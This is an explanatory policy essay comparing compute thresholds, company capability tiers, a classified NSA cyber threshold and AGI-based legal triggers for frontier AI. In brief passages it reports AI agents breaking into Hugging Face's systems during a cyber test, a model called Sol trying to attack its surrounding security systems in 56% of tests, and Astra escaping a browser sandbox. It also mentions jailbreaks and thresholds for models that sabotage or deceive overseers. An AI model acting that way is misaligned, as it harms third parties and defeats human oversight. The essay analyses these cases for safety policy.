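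The California report supports the filter with more reservations. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training compute alone and say that, if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter that picks out developers for closer scrutiny with little effort. They think test results and observed effects on the public match the aims of safety policy better than compute does. But they hesitate to rely on these because it is unclear which tests deserve enough trust, and a developer may not know how other people use its model, especially if anyone can download it.

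The American state laws require developers with large revenues to publish safety plans, which already serve as something like the second stage. In its plan, each developer must define its own capability thresholds, explain how it will test for them and say what it will do if a model crosses one. Because developers choose these thresholds, this stage may be less demanding than defenders of a two-stage system had in mind, although a developer that departs from its published plan can face a civil penalty.

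### The thresholds in December 2026

The three state laws use almost the same test, although New York's began differently. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the earlier version of the RAISE Act, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. That version also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million.

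Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended Act drops the cost conditions and the special rule on distillation, and adopts California's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. It also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities for their academic research on AI.

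Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the bill's thresholds as materially identical to those in California and New York. The main addition is a yearly independent third-party audit, which no other state requires. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three laws appear deliberately coordinated.

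| Law | Compute threshold | Condition for the strictest duties | Can a developer above the threshold argue its way out? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None beyond systemic-risk status | Yes, in exceptional cases | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Annual revenue over $500 million | No | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | Annual revenue over $500 million | No | From 1 January 2027 |
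| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Annual revenue over $500 million | No | From 1 January 2027; safety plan and audit from 2028 |

The example model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the EU's systemic-risk rules but outside all three state laws. With the extra reinforcement learning, it would also pass the state threshold. A developer with revenue of $300 million would then have to publish a basic report on the model and notify the states of critical safety incidents, but would not have to write a safety plan or, in Illinois, pay for an audit. Those duties would apply once the developer's revenue for a calendar year passed $500 million.

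The three states use the same thresholds, so a company can work out whether it is covered in all of them with one calculation and one check of its accounts. A company that only adapts someone else's model should usually find this easy to work out too. New York defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use, so a small business that lightly fine-tunes a frontier model appears to remain outside the law.

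Congress has considered the same threshold. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue was above $50 million. Under the three state laws, a company with no revenue can be a frontier developer. The draft would also have stopped states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, which would probably have displaced much of those laws.

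The sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. In the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the bill would cover only "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The bill keeps 10^26 operations as the entry threshold and adds higher tiers based on revenue and spending on AI.

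The bill also separates selection from restriction more fully than the state laws do. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their precautions continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model for up to 90 days at a time after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A large training run alone would never justify suspending or restricting a model. LegiScan's legislation-tracking page *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September 2026.

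### How a developer rebuts the EU presumption

The state thresholds are conclusive, so a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations cannot escape its duties by proving that the model is harmless. In the EU, Article 51 of the AI Act makes capability the legal test instead. A general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them.

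Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. With the notification, the developer may submit substantiated arguments that, "exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics mean that it does not present systemic risks and so should be left out of the class. If the Commission finds the arguments inadequate, the model stays in the class.

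For the example model, the developer might submit test results showing that it lags well behind the leading models, perhaps because its training went badly. A clean record in use would probably help less, because the presumption is about what the model can do. The two weeks may also begin before training has finished, since the Act is written on the assumption that developers plan their compute in advance. A developer rebutting the presumption at that point would have no finished model to test and would have to rely on forecasts or results from smaller versions.

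The presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the law said only that highly capable models were covered, the Commission would have to establish how capable each model was. Under the presumption, a model above the threshold is covered unless its developer produces good evidence that it is not highly capable, and the developer usually has the best access to that evidence. The Commission also does not have to examine models whose developers accept the classification.

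In the 100-model example, if developers rebutted the presumption for ten of the 22 harmless models above the threshold, 20 models would remain, and the share of dangerous ones would rise from 27% to 40%. If the Commission also released one dangerous model by mistake, the law would cover seven of the ten dangerous models instead of eight. Rebuttal therefore improves the fit only if the Commission judges the evidence well. The word "exceptionally" limits both the number of such mistakes and the relief that harmless models can expect.

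The Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that the threshold has missed. The developer must wait at least six months after designation to ask for a reassessment, and must give new, detailed and objective reasons.

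This flexibility reduces the certainty that makes a compute threshold attractive. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations knows that the presumption does not apply, but it cannot be sure that the Commission won't designate the model anyway. The uncertainty is smaller than it would be under a general standard, because most developers are far below the threshold and have no reason to expect designation.

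Courts could use compute without a threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's article suggests that a judge in a negligence case might treat a model's training compute as one sign of whether its developer should have foreseen serious harm. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside California's law, but its developer might still have to explain to a court why it did not expect such a large model to be dangerous.

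## The case for tiers based on measured capability

A compute figure helps a regulator or a judge guess what a model can do. Once the model exists, its developer can measure this more directly by testing it. Supporters of capability tiers want a model's safeguards to depend on the results of such tests, and leading AI companies have based safety policies on this idea since 2023.

Testing capability directly removes one of the two proxies between compute and risk. In the earlier example of nested proxies, the compute threshold caught 72% of dangerous models because 80 in 100 highly capable models exceeded it. A test that identified 95 in 100 highly capable models would raise that figure to 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%. If the test identified fewer than 80, the compute threshold would catch more. The argument depends on how reliable the tests are, and researchers disagree about that.

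A test result also shows the developer what to guard against. If a test finds that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, the developer knows to filter its answers about viruses. A developer who knew only that the model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train could not tell whether to do that or to keep the model away from other people's computers.

Finally, a developer can test a model before it has hurt anyone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) accepts that experience with released models reveals a lot about existing risks, but adds that new kinds of severe harm may call for safeguards before they first occur. The company counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Harm on that scale is too great to wait for a first case before acting. A model's clean record offers little reassurance, because a terrorist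 who wants help with a weapon needs only a model that follows instructions.

### If-then commitments

These tiers are based on what people often call an "if-then commitment", which requires a developer to have certain safeguards in place if its model has a certain dangerous ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its author developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One aim was to make companies work on safeguards with some urgency. If a company has said that training a model with ability X is unsafe without safeguards Y, it has to build Y to continue development.

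The timing matters because a company with a finished model and a competitor close behind has a strong incentive to decide that its existing safeguards are good enough. A promise made a year earlier, when nobody knew which model it would delay, is harder to argue away. Schauer defended following rules for much the same reason.

There is some evidence that advance planning works. Anthropic's policy updates (2026) include a plan from October 2024 for safeguards that none of its models needed yet. The plan described filters that would check questions and answers as users typed, slower monitoring of finished conversations, and a procedure for fixing "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get round a model's refusals. Anthropic introduced safeguards of this kind seven months later.

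### How a tier works

OpenAI's framework, last revised in April 2025, sets a High and a Critical threshold for ability in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers, in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

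Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests with warning thresholds set in advance. It tests a version that rarely refuses, and gives it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the scores with any other evidence and can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

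A High finding requires tighter security during development and effective safeguards before release. A Critical finding also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. The framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic doesn't name the tests in advance. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report in which it presents its evidence and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer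 make the final decision.

The research threshold shows how hard it is to define an ability precisely. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it met if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Suppose developers normally triple both the compute they use and the efficiency of training each year, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic's plans include keeping and analysing records of all its critical development work and having an outside expert review its reports.

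Google DeepMind calls its tiers Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, with a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The company runs "early warning" tests, set to raise an alert before a model reaches the level itself. The companies' entry-level tiers for weapons are broadly similar:

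| Company | Ability named | Test | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Automated tests with alarm scores, then closer study if needed | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Security during development; safeguards against misuse before release |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use potentially catastrophic weapons | Evaluations that the company chooses and reports on | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Protections at least as strong as its current ones |
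| Google DeepMind | Substantial help for people with limited resources to cause mass harm | Early-warning tests | Internal governance bodies | Tighter security; a written safety argument before general release |

None of these thresholds is a bright line like 10^26 operations. Terms like "meaningful" and "significant" require judgment, and the scores serve to prompt that judgment. In Kennedy's terms, the tiers are closer to standards, and each company applies them to itself. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants it. Anthropic guarantees an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the report's public version leaves out a lot.

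The state-law penalties for departing from a published safety plan add some outside pressure, but that plan does not have to include everything in the company's own policy. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for Californian and European requirements, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. A regulator may have little basis for objecting if the company drops one of those additional practices.

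Behaviour also matters in these policies. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what it has access to. A developer can show that such a system is safe by offering evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage. OpenAI likewise studies models' "ability and propensity" to undermine their own safeguards. Capability largely determines when the developer has to make a case for safety, and evidence about the model's behaviour can be part of that case.

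### What the companies changed or dropped

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, and several revisions made it less specific. In October 2024 it stopped fixing its tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss new risks or raise false alarms, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped the set safety margin between a model's current ability and the next threshold, saying that nobody yet knew how wide the margin should be. Anthropic had originally treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. It made that ability a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing, after concluding that the levels it had first considered did not justify those safeguards.

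In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not naturally emerge together, so a model might be far ahead in biology and ordinary in everything else.

The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic also stopped listing the controls that future models would need because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now favours asking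 developers for a strong argument that the risk is under control.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a very capable model, it still promises to delay its own until it can make a strong safety case or loses its lead. It makes a similar promise for cases where every competitor at that level has strong safeguards. A company loses least by waiting in these situations. In a close race against careless competitors, where an if-then commitment would be hardest to keep, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

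*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, found it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't fulfil. It welcomed the new Risk Reports but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A promise that nobody expects a company to keep gives no protection, but a company isn't much constrained if it can withdraw a promise once keeping it becomes burdensome.

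OpenAI has a similar exception, which lets it relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the competitor.

The April 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the abilities that OpenAI tracks, because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed remedies across society. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a research list, partly because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting. It dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in its decisions. Google DeepMind was looking at much the same technology, but five months later it added a tier for harmful manipulation, which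 is closely related to persuasion.

### A threshold that nobody could say the model had crossed

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 and applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. These combined stronger security against theft with measures to stop people using the model to make weapons. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out this ability, as it had for every earlier model, but it did not say that Opus 4 had it. It called the decision precautionary.

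An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under the ordinary safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. If the model had passed the threshold, the company needed the ASL-3 safeguards and a further assessment to confirm that it did not need still stronger ones. When a model was too close to the threshold for the ordinary safeguards but had not clearly passed it, Anthropic treated it as if it had.

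In practice, therefore, the safeguards were triggered because the company's tests did not show that the model was safely below the threshold. Like the EU's presumption, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, though here the developer also judges the proof. It also means that as the tests become less informative, the company can rule out less and a model needs the safeguards sooner.

A simple calculation shows when such caution makes sense. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, C the cost of the safeguards, and H the expected harm that they would prevent if it does. The safeguards are worth having when

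p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

Suppose that safeguards cost $30 million and, if they are needed, prevent $3 billion in expected harm. They are worthwhile once p, the probability that they are needed, exceeds 1%. At 5%, the company would be right to apply them even though they would be unnecessary 19 times out of 20. If the policy instead required the company to stop work on the model, at a cost of $2 billion, to prevent the same harm, p would have to exceed about 67%. Being unable to rule out the danger is therefore a good reason to add filters and locks, but a much weaker reason to abandon a model.

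The decision also shows how much control a company has over both halves of an if-then commitment, the capability threshold and the safeguards it triggers. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It gave a substantive reason, that dangerous users were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft. Even if that reason was sound, the company changed the safeguards it required of itself.

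Anthropic faced similar doubts about its research threshold in February 2026. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered much of what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

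On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. The company paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a private version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate sessions led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended web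 browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company judged its new safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later. Supporters of capability tiers can argue that the system worked, because the company found a dangerous ability before release, delayed parts of the work and strengthened its defences at real expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but was still promising a revision on 18 August, eleven days after the first warning. The same company also measured the ability, decided which safeguards were required and judged them good enough.

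Observed behaviour also prompted action. In an earlier incident, agents taking a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. The finding of 7 August then led OpenAI to monitor all use of Astra with software tools.

The two OpenAI models also resemble the imaginary pair at the start. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with the usual safeguards removed, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. A capability tier puts the heavier duties on Astra, but a trigger based on this behaviour would have flagged Sol.

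### A threshold set by the NSA

The US government has adopted a capability threshold of its own. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and defends sensitive government networks, sets that threshold after consulting other officials.

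The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before the model spreads. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or advance clearance for new models.

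This design goes further than the companies' own capability tiers in one respect, because a public official sets the threshold instead of the developer. The NSA may also know things about cyberattacks that AI companies don't. But crossing the threshold creates no legal duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that gaps could open if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the administration had acted more firmly elsewhere, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

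Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House showed the framework to selected companies on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that there were no plans to publish it.

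The public knows about the framework's contents from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose risks to national security, but that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the text expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. The exemption may not last, since Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told industry they were considering including such models.

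The exemption for open models fits poorly with the argument for measuring capability. Two models with the same score can do the same damage, and a developer can withdraw or monitor a closed model but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. A voluntary scheme may never have been likely to reach the Chinese companies behind some of the strongest open models, as the practical defence of the exemption holds, but that is no reason to leave out an American company willing to have its open model tested before release.

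### Can a threshold be secret?

A secret threshold lacks one of the main advantages of a rule, public notice, because developers and their customers can't look up whether it covers a model. In August, the public and much of the industry still didn't know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Secrecy also makes a rule less effective at constraining officials, because outsiders couldn't tell if the NSA moved its threshold to spare a favoured company.

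In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies, which have seen the text, while everyone else works without knowing what it says. Smaller and open-source developers had mostly missed the August briefings.

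The argument for keeping the tests secret is that a published set of detailed cyber tasks could show attackers which techniques the NSA takes most seriously, and perhaps which weaknesses it knows about. Developers could also train their models to do well or badly on the published tasks, so that scores no longer reflected the models' ability. OpenAI's experience with ExploitBench supports part of this argument. Once the company suspected that answers had leaked, it needed new material to measure what Astra could do.

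That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but not the rest of the scheme. An examination board can publish the syllabus and the pass mark while keeping the exam paper secret. Similarly, OpenAI published its definition of Critical cyber ability more than a year before Astra met it, and kept some of its tests private. The government could describe in plain language what a covered model can do and how a review works without releasing any of the test tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, so the fear of misuse does not explain why the White House has also kept the framework private.

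Developers who take part get some notice, because they can ask about their own models and the order lets officials share assessments with them. While the scheme remains voluntary, nobody is penalised for crossing a threshold they could not see. If Congress made the review compulsory but kept the threshold secret, a developer would have to ask the NSA to find out whether the law applied to its model.

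## The case for and against AGI as a legal trigger

Company tiers and the NSA's threshold each deal with particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. A law could instead use a general category, and forbid or restrict any system that counts as AGI, or as superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field.

A single category is easy to understand, even for a voter who has never heard of a floating-point operation. Governments negotiating a treaty will probably also find it easier to agree on giving up one thing than on a dozen technical tiers. A general category can also cover dangers that nobody has listed. A model might fall short of separate thresholds for biology, hacking and persuasion, but if it has moderate skill in all three and is good at long-range planning, it could do more damage than any single score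 suggests. And because a ban applies to building the system, it takes effect before the system can hurt anyone.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a ban in September 2026. Their bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department sets safety rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, which a company cannot write off as a business expense as it might a fine. Sanders compared the task to negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

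### What a ban has to measure

The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive ability or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Some campaigners define the forbidden technology as any AI that leads to human extinction. Such a ban would come too late, since nobody would be left to enforce it. The bill's second test is better because it concerns an ability rather than an event, but no safe experiment could show that a system has that ability. Officials would have to infer it from lesser abilities that testers can measure, such as a system's ability to copy itself to other computers, acquire money and computing power, or deceive the people who run it. A workable ban would name these precursors and set a limit for each.

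Nuclear agreements rely on precursors of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around "significant quantities", 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, because someone might be able to make a bomb from that much. Countries that coordinate their missile exports are strictest about missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Inspectors can weigh the material and engineers can calculate a missile's range long before an attack.

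Physicists could calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs because they understood chain reactions, but nobody has a comparable theory of how much skill at deception or self-copying makes an AI system uncontrollable. A legal limit set without such a theory could be precise and still miss the danger. The 1994 US assault weapons ban, for example, defined some banned rifles partly by features such as bayonet mounts, which had little to do with how deadly they were.

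Ordinary criminal law can have vague boundaries, such as the one between murder and manslaughter, because society can survive a court's mistake. A ban meant to prevent extinction has much less room for error. Suppose ten companies try to build a forbidden system, and the ban has an independent 80% chance of stopping each one. The chance that it stops all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the chance of stopping each company were 99%, the ban would stop all ten about 90% of the time. This favours an early and broad threshold if a single success would be catastrophic. Anyone who doubts that premise will mainly see a rule that forbids harmless systems.

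In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) finds a similar problem in proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces further improvements. Such a pause might or might not cover a coding agent that tidies a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, is unsure what a ban would prohibit without a clear and enforceable definition.

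If lawmakers listed measurable precursors, the ban would work through capability thresholds, much like the companies' tiers but enforced by a public authority. The word "superintelligence" would then mainly state the law's purpose, which could still help a court dealing with a dangerous system that matched none of the listed precursors.

### Slowing development instead of forbidding it

A ban has to classify every system as allowed or forbidden, while "pacing" would control how soon more capable systems arrive. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) followed in August with tentative proposals for domestic rules. The paper, by members of the AI Futures Project,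 which forecasts AI progress, defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction produce AI above a specified capability level.

Their simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside users. A second option would reserve at least 70% of computing power for those users and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, which would discourage them from using that share to build stronger models. The government would measure how fast capabilities were growing, partly with private tests, and adjust the percentages.

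The third option limits which models a company may use to automate its own AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. A company could start using a model completed in January for this research in October, by which time it might have a much better one that it could not yet use this way.

The last option is a cap on risk, enforced by outside assessors. One example in the proposal is a limit of less than 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under this limit for a year could impose a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12).

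Lifland and colleagues concede that the first three options use imperfect proxies for risk. They think the fourth is ideal, but warn that its subjective judgments leave it more exposed to a malicious or incompetent government. Although they define pacing by a capability level, the second and third options rely on shares of computing power and calendar dates, which auditors can check without deciding whether anything counts as AGI. Test results would move the limits up or down, so no single verdict would matter much, but someone would still have to decide when to begin.

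### The clause in the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

The one large-scale trial of AGI as a trigger was in a commercial contract. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows that definition through OpenAI's later dealings with Microsoft.

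In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. This let OpenAI raise money without selling the technology that its charter promised would benefit all of humanity.

The charter's wording was too loose for a legal trigger. It doesn't specify, for instance, whether to measure "most economically valuable work" by hours or by wages. If desk work made up 45% of the hours people work and 60% of the wages they earn, a system that outdid humans at every desk job and no physical one would be AGI by wages but not by hours.

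The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. According to a report in The Information that Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older wording about outperforming humans, so a system would have had to pass both tests. The figure gave the parties a measurable criterion and protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it earned $20 billion a year from then on, its profits would not total $100 billion until the end of 2033.

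Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, however, because it depends as much on the market as on the system. Two companies with identical systems would earn very different amounts if one had a monopoly and the other faced a price war. The test also concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so the parties could have argued about forecasts even if they had perfect accounts.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made (OpenAI, 2025). This addressed a conflict of interest, since a finding of AGI would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that share at 20%, which would be $8 billion a year on revenue of $40 billion. Payments of that size would give OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a strong reason to dispute it. OpenAI did not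 say in the announcement who would choose the experts or what test they would apply.

The same agreement reduced how much depended on the panel's verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds, which could apply without a verdict on AGI.

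In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said they had not changed their contract's definition of AGI or the process for determining whether it had been achieved. On 27 April they amended the deal again, and Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took that phrase to mean the AGI clause had ended.

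The companies said they wanted simplicity and certainty, and a date and a cap provide both. But they also had other reasons to renegotiate, so the difficulty of defining AGI may have played only a small part. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, that Microsoft had hinted it might dispute a related cloud deal, and that the new terms ended Microsoft's exclusive licence.

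The clause's history is still evidence that the AGI label works badly when a lot of money depends on it. Two companies with excellent lawyers and inside knowledge of the technology tried a verbal definition, a profit figure and a panel, then settled on dates. The history is weaker evidence about safety law. The clause never took effect, so nobody learned whether the panel could have reached a convincing verdict. The companies could also replace the trigger with a date because they only had to divide money and rights, whereas a regulator can't judge from a date alone whether a system is dangerous.

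A safety law triggered by AGI would also reverse the developer's incentives. Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations, and the process began only if OpenAI made the declaration. Under a safety law, the declaration would bring obligations, so a developer would have a strong reason not to make it. A public official would need the power to start the process, as the European Commission can when it designates a model as posing systemic risk.

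### One system, several verdicts

Even an honest panel would need a definition, and the leading definitions disagree. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current AI already counts as AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition and one position that rejects the question:

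| What the definition looks at | Is the claim supported? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position on a ladder of capability levels | No |
| Profile of abilities on psychological tests | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because AGI is not a yes-or-no matter | No verdict |

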